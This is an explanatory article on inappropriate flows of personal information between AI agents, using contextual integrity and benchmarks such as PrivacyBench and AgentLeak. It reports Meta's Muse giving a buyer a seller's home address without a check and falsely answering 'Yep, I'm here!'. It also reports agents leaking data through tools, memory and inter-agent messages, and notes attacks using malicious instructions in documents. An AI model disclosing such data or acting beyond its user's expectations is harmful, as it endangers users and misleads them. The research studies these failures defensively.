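# Inappropriate Information Flows Between Connected AI Agents

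## What makes an information flow inappropriate

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as reading files or sending messages, to carry out a task for someone. People and companies give agents access to mail, medical records and calendars, and the agents pass some of what they read to other agents, software tools and outside organisations. A flow of personal information among them is inappropriate when it violates the norms of the social setting the information came from. This can happen without any security failure. For example, an assistant with permission to read its user's medical letters may quote one in a message to the user's manager.

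*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. Someone tells a chatbot about a health problem to get advice, and the chatbot later draws on that conversation while drafting an email to a colleague. The person volunteered the information and may even have switched on the memory feature that kept it. The email is still a problem because it moves the information from a setting where people expect to talk about their health to one where they do not. Explaining why this violates privacy requires a theory that does not depend on secrets or break-ins, and researchers who study AI agents often borrow one from Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech.

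### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, introduced the theory to deal with public surveillance, such as street cameras, shopper cards and other records of what people do in plain view. Existing theories had trouble explaining why anyone should object to these. Nissenbaum argued that collecting and spreading information must suit the context and follow its rules about who may pass what to whom. The theory draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's view of society as separate spheres, each with its own standards of justice.

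In the book *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2009) defines a context as a structured social setting with its own activities, roles, norms and purposes. Health care, education, employment and friendship are examples. The activities, roles and norms make sense only in light of the purposes. In an earlier essay of the same title, Nissenbaum (2007) imagines a visitor from outer space who reports on the roles and routines of a hospital but leaves out that it exists to relieve illness. The audience back home could not make sense of the report.

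A context's flow norms are its norms about personal information. In medicine, for example, they determine what patients tell their doctors and what doctors may tell anyone else. Many flow norms are unwritten. No statute forbids repeating the details of a friend's troubled marriage, but the friend would have good reason to be angry with anyone who did.

A complete flow norm has five parameters. Three of them are people or organisations acting in a role: the sender, the recipient and the subject, meaning the person the information is about. The others are the information type, such as a diagnosis or a salary, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the sender passes the information on. (The 2004 article had separate norms for which information suits a setting and for where it may travel next. Attempts to formalise the theory showed that both did the same job, so they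 became parameters of a single norm.)

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. A common one is confidentiality, which forbids the recipient from passing the information on. Others are consent and compulsion, as when a witness must answer under oath. Friends who share confidences expect reciprocity, but patients don't expect it from their doctors. In slides for a talk, Nissenbaum (2013) adds buying, stealing and disclosure under a warrant, and describes the range of principles as indefinitely large.

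Changing any one parameter can turn an appropriate flow into a violation. For example, a clinic can appropriately send a patient's blood test result to a specialist who is treating the patient. If the clinic sends the result to the patient's employer instead, the recipient is wrong. If the specialist gets the result from a receptionist's husband, who heard about it over dinner, the sender is wrong. The subject is wrong if the clinic also sends a result for the patient's sister, whom the specialist has never met, and the information type is wrong if the clinic includes notes from marriage counselling. If the specialist buys the result in order to sell the patient a food supplement, only the transmission principle has changed.

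Nissenbaum's cases often involve people who felt wronged but had trouble saying why. It is inappropriate for a personnel officer to ask a candidate for a bank manager's job about marital status, although the same question is fine on a date. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, discusses the defence that a video camera in a public place reveals nothing a passer-by could not see. The camera still removes reciprocity, because the people it films can no longer see who is watching them. In the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the firm that gathered data from Facebook, people objected both to the lack of consent and to that firm receiving the data.

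A description of a flow is incomplete until it has a value for all five parameters. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of information practices. When a description left out a parameter, people could interpret it differently. A user's instruction to an agent, such as "do not share medical information", has the same problem because it specifies only one parameter, the type of information. An agent that followed it literally could not book a doctor's appointment. To make an exception, the agent would have to guess which recipients and conditions the user had in mind.

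Nissenbaum treats breaking a norm as a prima facie violation, which creates a presumption against the new practice. If good reasons could not overturn that presumption, the theory would defend whatever people already do. These reasons include the interests of those affected and wider political values, but the most distinctive ones come from the purposes of the context. If patients fear that their medical information will reach employers, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and, with an infectious disease, other people's. The same purposes can count against the patient's wishes, as when doctors report certain diseases to public health officials.

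Some flows are not covered by any existing norm. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call for further evaluation of both these flows and flows that depart from a norm in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*. AI agents may produce many flows that no existing norm covers, and researchers disagree about whether the theory of contextual integrity needs revising as a result, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026).

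### Why secrecy and control are not enough

Older accounts of privacy are simpler. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quote two of them, both from legal scholars. Ruth Gavison defines privacy as "a limitation of others' access to an individual", and Charles Fried defines it as "the control we have over information about ourselves".

If privacy means limited access or secrecy, every useful disclosure reduces it. By this definition, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up privacy in exchange for treatment, and a taxpayer who declares earnings gives it up to the state. Nissenbaum thinks this undermines the case for privacy, because people then have to give up privacy for almost anything else of value. Under contextual integrity, neither person loses privacy, since both flows are appropriate. Nissenbaum does grant that secrecy is the clearer idea.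 It would also be much easier to program, since an agent can keep every secret by sending nothing, but such an agent would be useless as an assistant.

Control by the subject is only one transmission principle among many, although it fits better with how people talk about their data and with the consent boxes on websites. It does not apply to a witness under oath, and where it does apply, it can be far too coarse. A user who clicks "allow access to mail" has agreed that an agent may read the mail, but has not said whether the agent may repeat a line from it to the user's landlord six weeks later.

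### Breaches and inappropriate flows

A breach occurs when someone accesses information without authorisation. An inappropriate flow violates a flow norm, whether or not anyone got past a security barrier. The two often occur together, as in an ordinary data theft, but each can occur alone.

| | Flow appropriate | Flow inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Access authorised** | A clinic's agent reads a patient's file and sends the patient the time of the next appointment. | **An assistant with permission to read its user's medical letters tells the user's manager the diagnosis.** |
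| **Access not authorised (a breach)** | A paramedic guesses the passcode of an unconscious patient's phone to check for allergies. | A thief copies a clinic's patient files and sells them. |

The flows at issue between connected agents are in the bold cell at the upper right. Passwords and access permissions separate the upper row from the lower one but do little to distinguish the columns. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, makes the same distinction between what an agent's permissions allow it to disclose and what it ought to disclose in the circumstances.

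Official definitions of a breach vary. The glossary entry *breach* from NIST, the US standards institute, also counts cases where an authorised user accesses personal information for an unauthorised purpose, which includes part of the bold cell. *Personal data breaches*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, defines a breach as a security incident that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other things. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates who got in from where the information went.

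### Agents and their connections

An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for. Its tools are the outside functions it can call, such as a database query, a calendar search or a program that sends mail. Its memory is what it stores for later steps or sessions. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, and that something an agent writes to memory in one session can appear in another, even one with a different user.

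Broad permissions are hard to avoid. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the example of an assistant that books a lunch. It should use its owner's free times and favourite restaurants without revealing the other appointments in the calendar. However, it has to read those appointments to find out which times are free. Blocking access to the calendar would prevent the disclosure but also stop the assistant from booking the lunch.

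Two open standards carry much of the traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the industry standard for linking agents to applications. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other, including across organisations. An agent publishes a description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use that description to send it tasks, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

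### An example: the return to work

An invented example shows how these elements combine. A supermarket employee returns to work on Monday 11 January after ten weeks away with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. For the first six weeks, she may work at most four hours a day. She has an appointment at an oncology clinic every second Thursday morning and still takes anti-nausea tablets.

Four agents exchange data about her return:

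- The employee's assistant reads her mail and calendar and makes arrangements on her behalf.
- The clinic's records agent answers requests for medical documents.
- The insurer's claims agent handles the policy that replaces part of her wages while she cannot work full time. Her employer bought this policy for its staff.
- The employer's rota agent draws up the shifts.

The information in the table below is all about the employee, who is also the patient. Her assistant and the records agent may exchange all of it, because the assistant acts for her and the records agent acts for the people treating her. Information for the rota agent should come from the assistant, while the claims agent may receive information from either the assistant or the clinic.

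| Information | May the employer's rota agent receive it? | May the insurer's claims agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | Yes, only for scheduling | Yes, only to calculate her payments |
| Permitted hours | Yes, only for scheduling | Yes, only to calculate her payments |
| Appointment times | Only as hours when she cannot work, with no place or reason | No; her payments do not depend on them |
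| Diagnosis | No | Yes, with her consent and in confidence, only to assess the claim |
| Medication | No | Yes, with her consent and in confidence, only to assess the claim |

Since the employer pays for the policy, the claims agent may also confirm the return date to the rota agent. Everything else the insurer holds about her stays with the insurer. Real workplaces will differ by country and contract, but the table is specific enough to test a message against.

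If the rota agent asks when she is free in the week of 18 January, "Not before one o'clock on Thursday" is an appropriate reply. "At the oncology clinic until one o'clock on Thursday" has the same sender, recipient and subject and answers the same question, but it also reveals the place, which strongly hints at the diagnosis. The rota agent may have her permitted hours for planning shifts, but if it asks for them again because a manager is deciding on a promotion, sending the same four-hour limit to the same recipient would violate the norm's conditions.

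Neither case requires unauthorized access. The assistant has permission to read the calendar, where Thursday's entry is titled "Oncology", and to write to the rota agent.

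## How an agent discloses too much in a single step

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, deal with the buyers. Robb meant it as an experiment, according to the Associated Press' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Within a day, a stranger came to his building late in the evening to collect the keyboard. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse had agreed to the pickup and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse answered "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb was out and knew nothing about the pickup. The buyer waited from about 9:15 to 9:38 and then left a negative rating, according to a message from Muse described in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace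 buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026).

In terms of contextual integrity, the sender was Muse, writing as Robb, the recipient was a prospective buyer, the subject was Robb and the information type was a home address. None of this is unusual, since people who sell things from home routinely tell buyers where to come. The problem was the transmission principle, because a seller normally gives out the address after agreeing to a particular visit, and Muse sent it under a general permission to answer messages. Muse's reply that Robb was at home was false, but a true answer would have revealed to a stranger that the flat was empty.

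Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026), which cites Business Insider. A later secondary account, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), adds that he chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit, but learned afterwards that the permission covered a reply template with his address in it.

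Meta and Robb disagreed about what had happened. David Singleton of the Muse team first said that in similar reports, Muse turned out to have followed instructions and asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer was already there. According to EconoTimes, Singleton later said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". An information flow can be inappropriate without such a breach, so the finding may well be true but does not answer Robb's complaint.

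Meta's executives worried that people who have to approve every small action start to approve by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse is therefore meant to ask before sensitive actions but go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Telling a buyer whether a keyboard comes with a charging cable is low-risk, but telling them where to collect it is riskier.

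### From the request to the message

Robb had at least typed in the address for buyers to use. An assistant that works from a whole mailbox must first find the facts it needs among many it should not repeat.

Suppose the supermarket's rota agent asks the returning employee's assistant when she can work in her first six weeks, from 11 January to 21 February. The assistant searches her mail and calendar and finds a letter in which the clinic confirms that she can return on 11 January after treatment for lymphoma. The clinic limits her to four hours a day until 21 February and tells her to keep taking her anti-nausea tablets. The assistant also finds calendar entries titled "Oncology" on the mornings of 21 January, 4 February and 18 February, and a long exchange with her sister about how she is coping.

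The rota agent needs the return date, the four-hour limit and the three mornings when she cannot work. But the date and the limit are in the same sentence as the diagnosis, and the title of each calendar entry gives the reason for her absence. The assistant is allowed to read all of this, but it has to separate what the rota agent needs from the rest and choose who will see the reply. It could answer the rota agent alone, answer everyone who received the request, or put the hours in a calendar that the whole store can see.

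*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research and ETH Zurich, builds tests around these difficulties. It makes tasks harder by adding irrelevant items for the agent to search through, surrounding useful material with protected facts, putting sensitive content inside documents that the agent has to forward, and making some requests vague. For example, "Let work know about January" leaves the agent to decide what the user's employer needs to know.

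### What goes wrong

A direct disclosure is a single transfer that is inappropriate in itself. The simplest kind occurs when the agent sends a protected fact to someone who should not have it. The employee's assistant would do this if it copied the clinic's sentence, including the diagnosis, into its reply. In a pilot study by Staab and colleagues, an agent that had to share details about volunteers told a food bank coordinator about one volunteer's recovery from addiction. The coordinator had no reason to know about the recovery, so better wording would not have helped.

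An agent can also send more detail than the task requires, such as the place of an appointment when the rota agent needs only the hours. The assistant might also attach the clinic's letter as proof of the four-hour limit. Which details are needed depends on the recipient. The insurer's claims agent may receive the diagnosis, but it should not get her whole calendar. In the pilot, an agent forwarded a smart building's logs to an outside vendor without removing biometric data and restricted access records.

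Oversharing was the largest root cause of leaks in every undefended model whose failures Staab and colleagues classified, accounting for 46.2% to 71.4% of the steps with leaks, depending on the model.

A reply can also be appropriate for the person who asked but not for everyone else who receives it. If the supermarket's request was copied to all the staff and the assistant replies to everyone, her colleagues learn that she can work only four hours a day. The rota agent is allowed this information so that it can plan shifts, but her colleagues don't need it. The assistant can also disclose too much if it blocks out her Thursday mornings by sharing the original calendar entries, because they are titled "Oncology".

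The pilot included several failures of this kind. An agent sending out the itinerary for a family reunion told a vendor and the family group about health needs, a separation and a proposal. Another, while scheduling a meeting to dismiss an employee, told the employee about a covert investigation and a plan to revoke login credentials. Larger audiences make the task harder because each item has to be appropriate for every reader. Staab and colleagues cite the MuPPET benchmark, in which assistants that spoke for one user leaked substantially more in group conversations.

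The hardest failures to detect are those where the agent leaves out the protected fact but sends enough for the recipient to deduce it. Suppose the assistant writes that the employee would rather not work on the fish counter, because strong smells make her sick, and that she must keep away from anyone with a cold. The message does not mention an illness, a clinic or a drug, but her manager knows she has been away for ten weeks and can work only four hours a day, and will probably guess that she has had cancer treatment. A filter that searched for "lymphoma" or "oncology" would let the message through. "Please keep her off the fish counter for now" would have been enough for the rota.

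In the pilot, an agent sent a manager a meeting agenda that mentioned deviations from procedure and remedial actions. The manager was the subject of a confidential audit and could work out from the agenda that the audit was under way. Whether a phrase reveals too much depends on who reads it. "Medical hardship" is vague to most people, but a hospital that is owed money can compare the phrase with its own clinical records.

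Any answer about the employee's availability hints at the reason for it, but some answers reveal more than others. Three Thursday mornings off, two weeks apart, suggest regular appointments of some kind. This hint is acceptable under the norms in the example because nobody could plan the shifts without knowing those hours. An agent therefore has to judge how much a message would reveal to its particular reader and whether the task justifies it.

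### The OpenClaw pilot

The pilot used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on a language model of the user's choice. Staab and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it access to invented mail, notes, calendars and social media. They assigned it 39 sequences of errands, each for one user, with 240 steps in total. Each sensitive fact had an allow-set, the list of people permitted to learn it. Two LLM judges, language models that assess an agent's output, examined each step. One checked whether a sensitive fact had reached anyone outside its allow-set, and the other checked whether the agent had done what the user asked. Reading private documents did not count as a failure, since agents often need to read them.

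The judges found privacy failures on 87 of the 240 steps, a leakage rate of 36%. The agent had completed its task on 67 of those steps.

Success at a task also reveals little about whether the agent protected privacy. The judges recorded task failures on 52 of the 240 steps. The agent leaked information on 38% of those steps and on 36% of the 188 where it succeeded. A user who checked only whether the itinerary had been sent or the meeting was in the calendar would have had no reason to suspect a leak.

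The pilot was small and used one small model. It is mainly useful for its examples, which show the same few mistakes in health care, personnel management, finance, computer security and family life.

### From single steps to whole sequences

Staab and colleagues then used the same method to build a much larger test, PrivacyBench. (An unrelated benchmark from December 2025 has the same name.) It contains 986 sequences of four to eight steps each, for a total of 5,873 steps. In one sequence, a plant sitter called Cynthia should receive the door code and a plant care guide, but none of the user's unrelated secrets. The agent has about 27 emails, notes and other items to search at each step, and new ones arrive between steps.

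No item carries a label such as "confidential", so the agent must infer from the social setting who may know what. The researchers also checked that an agent could complete every task without disclosing a protected fact to anyone outside its allow-set.

They tested six models with no privacy defence and only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. The table shows the share of steps and of whole sequences in which the judge found no leak. A single leak fails the whole sequence. The calculated column shows the step rate raised to the sixth power, and the last column shows average utility, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks on a scale from 0 to 1.

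| Model | Steps without a leak | Sequences without a leak | Calculated for six independent steps | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 52.9% | 51.4% | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | 51.6% | 47.1% | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 38.3% | 33.7% | 0.922 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 37.8% | 33.7% | 0.964 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5% | 14.6% | 11.3% | 0.902 |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 0.892 |

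Sequences pass less often than single steps mostly because each added step is another chance to fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 89.5% of the steps. If each step passed independently with that probability, a sequence of six would pass with probability 0.895⁶, or about 0.51. An error rate that seems tolerable for one email would therefore lead to a disclosure for about half of all users over six errands.

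All six measured rates are 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points higher than the calculated ones. The calculation assumes that all steps are equally risky and unrelated, which is unlikely. Some sequences probably have more awkward combinations of people and secrets, so leaks cluster in those and more of the other sequences have none. Suppose an agent passed 99% of steps in half of the sequences and 80% in the other half. Its average would still be 89.5%, but about 60% of six-step sequences would pass. The varying lengths also raise the rate slightly, because shortening a sequence raises its chance of passing by more than lengthening it by the same number of steps lowers it.

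Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model for which Staab and colleagues report leaks by position, showed little sign of leaking more as private material accumulated. It leaked on 9.6% to 12.4% of steps at each of the first seven positions. For this model at least, longer sequences fail more often mainly because they offer more opportunities to leak.

As in the pilot, most leaks (85.6% to 92.3%, depending on the model) occurred on steps where the agent achieved its task. More than nine in ten of the leaking steps involved an email, but the researchers attribute this to their tasks, which rely heavily on email. Calendar entries and social media posts appeared less often and create different risks, since more people may see them.

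These rates do not measure how often agents leak information in ordinary use, because the mailboxes are synthetic and the researchers put traps in them. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so the small lead of Gemini 3.8 Flash over Claude Sonnet 4.6 should be treated with caution. Staab and colleagues checked outputs by hand but acknowledge that biases may remain.

### Offices and websites

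CI-Work, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues published in 2026, applies a similar test in company settings. An agent retrieves essential and sensitive entries together and must pass on only the essential ones. The benchmark has 125 starting scenarios and 1,000 entries. The recipient may be above or below the user in the company, at the same level, in a diagonal relation to the user, or outside the company. The recipient matters because the same fact can be appropriate to share with a manager but not with a customer.

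According to Staab and colleagues, CI-Work shows that agents with higher utility tend to commit more privacy violations, and their own results are consistent with this. The obvious explanation is that an agent that forwards the clinic's whole letter to the rota agent will certainly include the return date and the permitted hours, and so will score well for completeness. An agent that shortens the letter may leave out details the rota agent needs.

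However, PrivacyBench's comparison of models gives this pattern little support. Gemini 3.8 Flash had both the highest utility and the fewest leaks, while Kimi K2 had lower utility and leaked on almost a third of its steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest utility of the six models and ranked second on privacy. Passing on more information may raise both utility and leakage, but models also differ in how well they separate what a recipient needs from the other information they find with it.

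An agent can disclose information on a website without writing a message. Suppose the employee asks her assistant to buy a hat. The assistant has read her mail, so it goes straight to the shop's page of headwear for chemotherapy patients. The shop can record the visit, link it to her account, and deduce her illness from the choice of page.

Roh and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of disclosure in SPILLage, a benchmark of 180 tasks on two live shopping sites. The agents had information about the user that the tasks did not require. According to Staab and colleagues, the agents overshared five times as often through actions such as clicks and navigation as through written text. Tests that check only an agent's messages would miss most of this oversharing.

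Another web benchmark, AgentDAM, has 246 tasks on three web applications, including shopping and discussion sites. It tests data minimisation, the principle of using and sharing only the data a task needs. Any use of sensitive data the task does not require counts as a leak, whoever receives it. Its leakage rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of PrivacyBench, which counts a disclosure only if the recipient is outside the allow-set.

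### What models judge and what they do

A language model may answer correctly that an employer should not learn an employee's diagnosis and then, acting as her assistant, send the employer a letter that contains it. Shao and colleagues studied this gap in 2024 with PrivacyLens, a benchmark built from 493 privacy-sensitive situations. They expanded each situation into a short story and then into a record of an agent's work that stops just before the last step, which the model had to complete. Researchers can then compare a model's answers about a situation with its actions in it. Staab and colleagues cite PrivacyLens among the evidence that models disclose sensitive information even when they show an understanding of privacy boundaries.

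PrivacyLens is easier than an agent's real work in one respect, because the model receives all the relevant material at the start and takes only one action. Still, when Staab and colleagues ran its 493 cases with an undefended agent, it completed the task without a detected leak in only 48.5% of them. Some of the recorded failures may be spurious. When the researchers examined 91 cases that the judge had marked as privacy failures in a run with their own defence, they found that only 47 were the agent's fault. Most of the others resulted from errors in the test cases or the judging, and nine were highly ambiguous.

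Part of the explanation for the gap may be that a question about privacy already does some of the work. Someone who asks whether an employer should learn a diagnosis has picked out the recipient, the subject and the information type. An assistant that has to arrange shifts must notice for itself that a sentence in a letter raises the question. Several results that Staab and colleagues summarise fit this explanation:

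- In CI-Bench, a set of 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails, models judged flows markedly better when the relevant norm was stated.
- In ConfAIde, a benchmark of short written situations, the models' judgements moved further from people's as the situations became richer.
- PrivacyLens-Live turned 150 PrivacyLens cases into tasks in which agents had to fetch the data themselves through MCP or communicate with other agents. They leaked more than in the original format.

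Failing to notice that information is private probably doesn't explain every leak. In a few of the less common failures in PrivacyBench, Staab and colleagues found that an agent recognised that information was private but did not act accordingly. Adding a general instruction to preserve the user's privacy did little to help. Across the three models they tested it on, the share of steps without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell from 89.5% to 86.3%.

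The researchers' defence, PrivacyFlow, makes a model work through, before it acts, who would receive each item and what that person could infer. With this defence, the same models leaked information in 53% to 80% fewer steps. This suggests that the models already had much of the necessary judgement but did not reliably use it while carrying out a task.

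## Messages and memory that users do not see

PrivacyBench and most similar tests examine what an agent sends to the outside world. But many assistants now consist of several agents. A coordinating agent splits up the task, hands the parts to worker agents and assembles their results, and the user sees only the final answer. An internal channel is a path within the system that users do not normally see, such as messages between agents or shared memory. Information can flow inappropriately through an internal channel without appearing in the final answer.

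Suppose the returning employee's assistant works this way. The rota agent asks when she is free in the week of 18 January and gets an appropriate reply: "Not before one o'clock on Thursday." But the coordinating agent had asked a drafting agent to write the reply and attached the clinic's whole letter. A calendar agent had left a note about her oncology appointments in the shared memory. The calendar agent had also included the appointment's title when it asked an outside travel service how long the journey from the clinic to the store takes. Anyone who checked only the reply would approve it, because it shows none of these disclosures.

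### Why agents pass on so much

A worker agent knows only what the coordinator gives it, and the easiest way to brief it is to send it everything. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system whose scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. The paper also examines software frameworks for building such systems. In CrewAI, messages between agents carry the full context of the task. In MetaGPT, every agent can see every other agent's messages, and in AutoGPT, any step can read anything in memory.

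Some products let the coordinator choose how much of its context a subagent inherits. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an ordinary subagent starts fresh, while a "fork" inherits everything its parent has seen, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). By default, Claude can start a fork on its own. The handbook recommends giving each subagent an exact question and naming the sources and tools it may use.

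Limiting the context that sub-agents receive need not make them worse at their work. *AOrchestra* (2026) reports a comparison on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. Sub-agents received only an instruction, the main agent's entire context, or a selection from it. Those given a selection scored best, because sub-agents with only an instruction lacked details from earlier steps and those with the entire context had to deal with irrelevant material. However, the main agent selected context for its relevance to the task, so the selection may still include information the sub-agent should not have.

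Agents can also send too much data to tools. As a demonstration, El Yagoubi and colleagues built a deliberately flawed investment adviser in CrewAI. One flaw was a compliance step that told agents to check a client's bank account number with a calculator. Four of the five models they tried sent sensitive data to tools. In a separate sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents included sensitive data in their tool requests in 62% to 86% of them, while their final outputs contained almost no sensitive data.

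### AgentLeak's seven channels

AgentLeak, the benchmark that El Yagoubi and colleagues built, distinguishes seven channels. The right-hand column applies them to the returning employee.

| Channel | What it carries | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| C1: final output | The answer to the user or another recipient | The reply to the rota agent names the oncology clinic. |
| C2: messages between agents | Instructions and results | The coordinator attaches the clinic's letter. |
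| C3: tool inputs | Requests to outside services | The travel service receives the appointment's title. |
| C4: tool outputs | What the tools return | A mail search also returns her letters to her sister. |
| C5: shared memory | Notes for other agents or later steps | A note records her diagnosis. |
| C6: logs | Records of what the system did | The log includes the agent's reasoning about her illness. |
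| C7: stored files | Documents the agents create | A saved summary lists her medication. |

Only C2 and C5 are classified as internal, because the other five channels cross the system's boundary. Users rarely look at logs or tool requests either, so they can learn little about those channels from a clean answer.

Each scenario has a "vault" of sensitive fields, *V*, and a smaller set *A* of fields that the task needs. A run leaks if at least one field outside the allowed set appears in at least one channel, either word for word or in a close paraphrase. In symbols:

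∃ *vᵢ* ∈ *V* \ *A*, ∃ *Cⱼ* ∈ *C* : sim(*vᵢ*, content(*Cⱼ*)) > τ

Here *C* is the set of seven channels, sim measures how closely a channel's content matches a field, and τ is a threshold that the researchers set at 0.72. The typical vault has 29 fields, and the task needs three of them. For the rota request, the allowed set would contain the return date, the permitted hours and the times when the employee cannot work. The diagnosis is not in that set, so the coordinator's message to the drafting agent counts as a leak.

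The formula has no term for the recipient. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that a field may be allowed in one channel and not in another, but their table of definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised inside the system. Under that stricter definition, even the fields the worker needs would count as leaks.

### What the output check missed

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The researchers ran each scenario on five models, all now old: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Of these runs, 21 failed, leaving 4,979 traces (records of a run). Each trace contains two attempts at the same task, one by a single agent and one by a coordinator with one worker. The full-scale results cover final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory.

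The single agent leaked in its final output in 43.2% of traces, and the pair of agents in 27.2%. Splitting the work reduced leaks in the output, although the coordinator also received more structured instructions, which may have made it less wordy. Of the pair's traces, 68.8% had a leak in messages between the agents, 46.7% had one in shared memory, and 68.9% had one in the output, messages or memory. Every trace with a leak in memory also had one in the messages or the output, so checking memory as well would not have identified any more leaking traces.

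In El Yagoubi and colleagues' study, audits of the final output miss about 60% of the traces that leak, more than the "41.7% of violations" the paper reports. The 41.7% is a share of all traces, including those with no leak. In 2,076 of 4,979 traces, the output was clean but an internal channel leaked. Leaks occurred in 68.9% of all traces, and 27.2% had a leak in the output. Dividing 41.7 by 68.9 gives the share of leaking traces that an output audit misses.

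The last column of the next table makes the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Traces with a leak in the output | Traces with a leak in messages | Traces with a clean output and an internal leak | Leaking traces an output audit misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
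| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |

An output audit is most likely to miss leaks from the two models whose outputs contained the fewest leaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in both channels, but an audit of its answers alone would have missed almost nine in ten of its leaking traces.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. Half of the scenarios include an attack, such as a malicious instruction in a document, but the agents' messages leaked about as often without an attack (69.3% of traces) as with the strongest attacks (66.3%). In a smaller test of four frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The researchers attribute this lower rate to the absence of attacks, but attacks made little difference in the main test, so the scenarios or the configuration probably account for the gap.

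Scoring errors make the leak rates somewhat uncertain. An LLM judge found most of the leaks, because 82% of them were paraphrases. In validation, the judge and the simpler pattern checks missed about 7% of real leaks and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean passages. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because of the missed leaks, but false alarms raise the rates, and a single false alarm is enough to mark a whole trace as leaking.

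Like audits, defences at the system's outer edge miss leaks in internal messages and memory. In scenarios designed to test these defences, a filter on the final output cut output leaks from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. An instruction to protect privacy cut output leaks to 19% but internal leaks only to 29%. The researchers then built a filter for messages and memory, which reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% in 120 scenarios, while the rate of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. This filter used the benchmark's own list of allowed fields, which no real system would have.

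### Is sharing inside one system a violation?

When the employee's coordinating agent passes the clinic's letter to the drafting agent, both act for her and nobody else learns its contents. Contextual integrity describes flows between people or organisations in particular roles. If the two agents have the same owner and the same role, it is doubtful that any information has left its context. A human assistant who reads the letter and writes a short reply has not disclosed the diagnosis either. Staab and colleagues similarly did not count reading private documents as a failure in their pilot.

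AgentLeak is stricter because it also applies data minimisation inside the system. A worker that needs three fields should receive only those three, even if it is trustworthy. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a choice. They distinguish oversharing that breaks a minimisation policy, oversharing that makes a later breach more likely, and an actual breach in which data reaches an unauthorised party. Their benchmark measures the first, and they do not claim that every case is an actual breach.

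The minimisation rule makes practical sense because every extra copy of the information may end up in a log, stay in memory longer than intended or reach an attacker. Later agents may also pass it to an outsider, a problem that *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) addresses. These are risks, however, and to decide whether an inappropriate flow has occurred, an evaluator has to know who can read the channel. If another company runs the drafting agent, that company has received the diagnosis. If the employee's husband uses the same assistant and can search its memory, he may have received it too. AgentLeak's 68.8% therefore measures how often agents' messages contain more than the task needs, not how often a person or organisation learned something they should not have.

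*Loose Lips* (2026), which studies agents that remember earlier conversations, similarly criticizes AgentLeak for testing whether sensitive data can be extracted through a channel, rather than whether cooperating agents break norms in ordinary use. The point about extraction is too harsh, since the ordinary traces leaked as often as the attacked ones. The point about norms is stronger, because a list of allowed fields leaves out most of what makes a flow appropriate.

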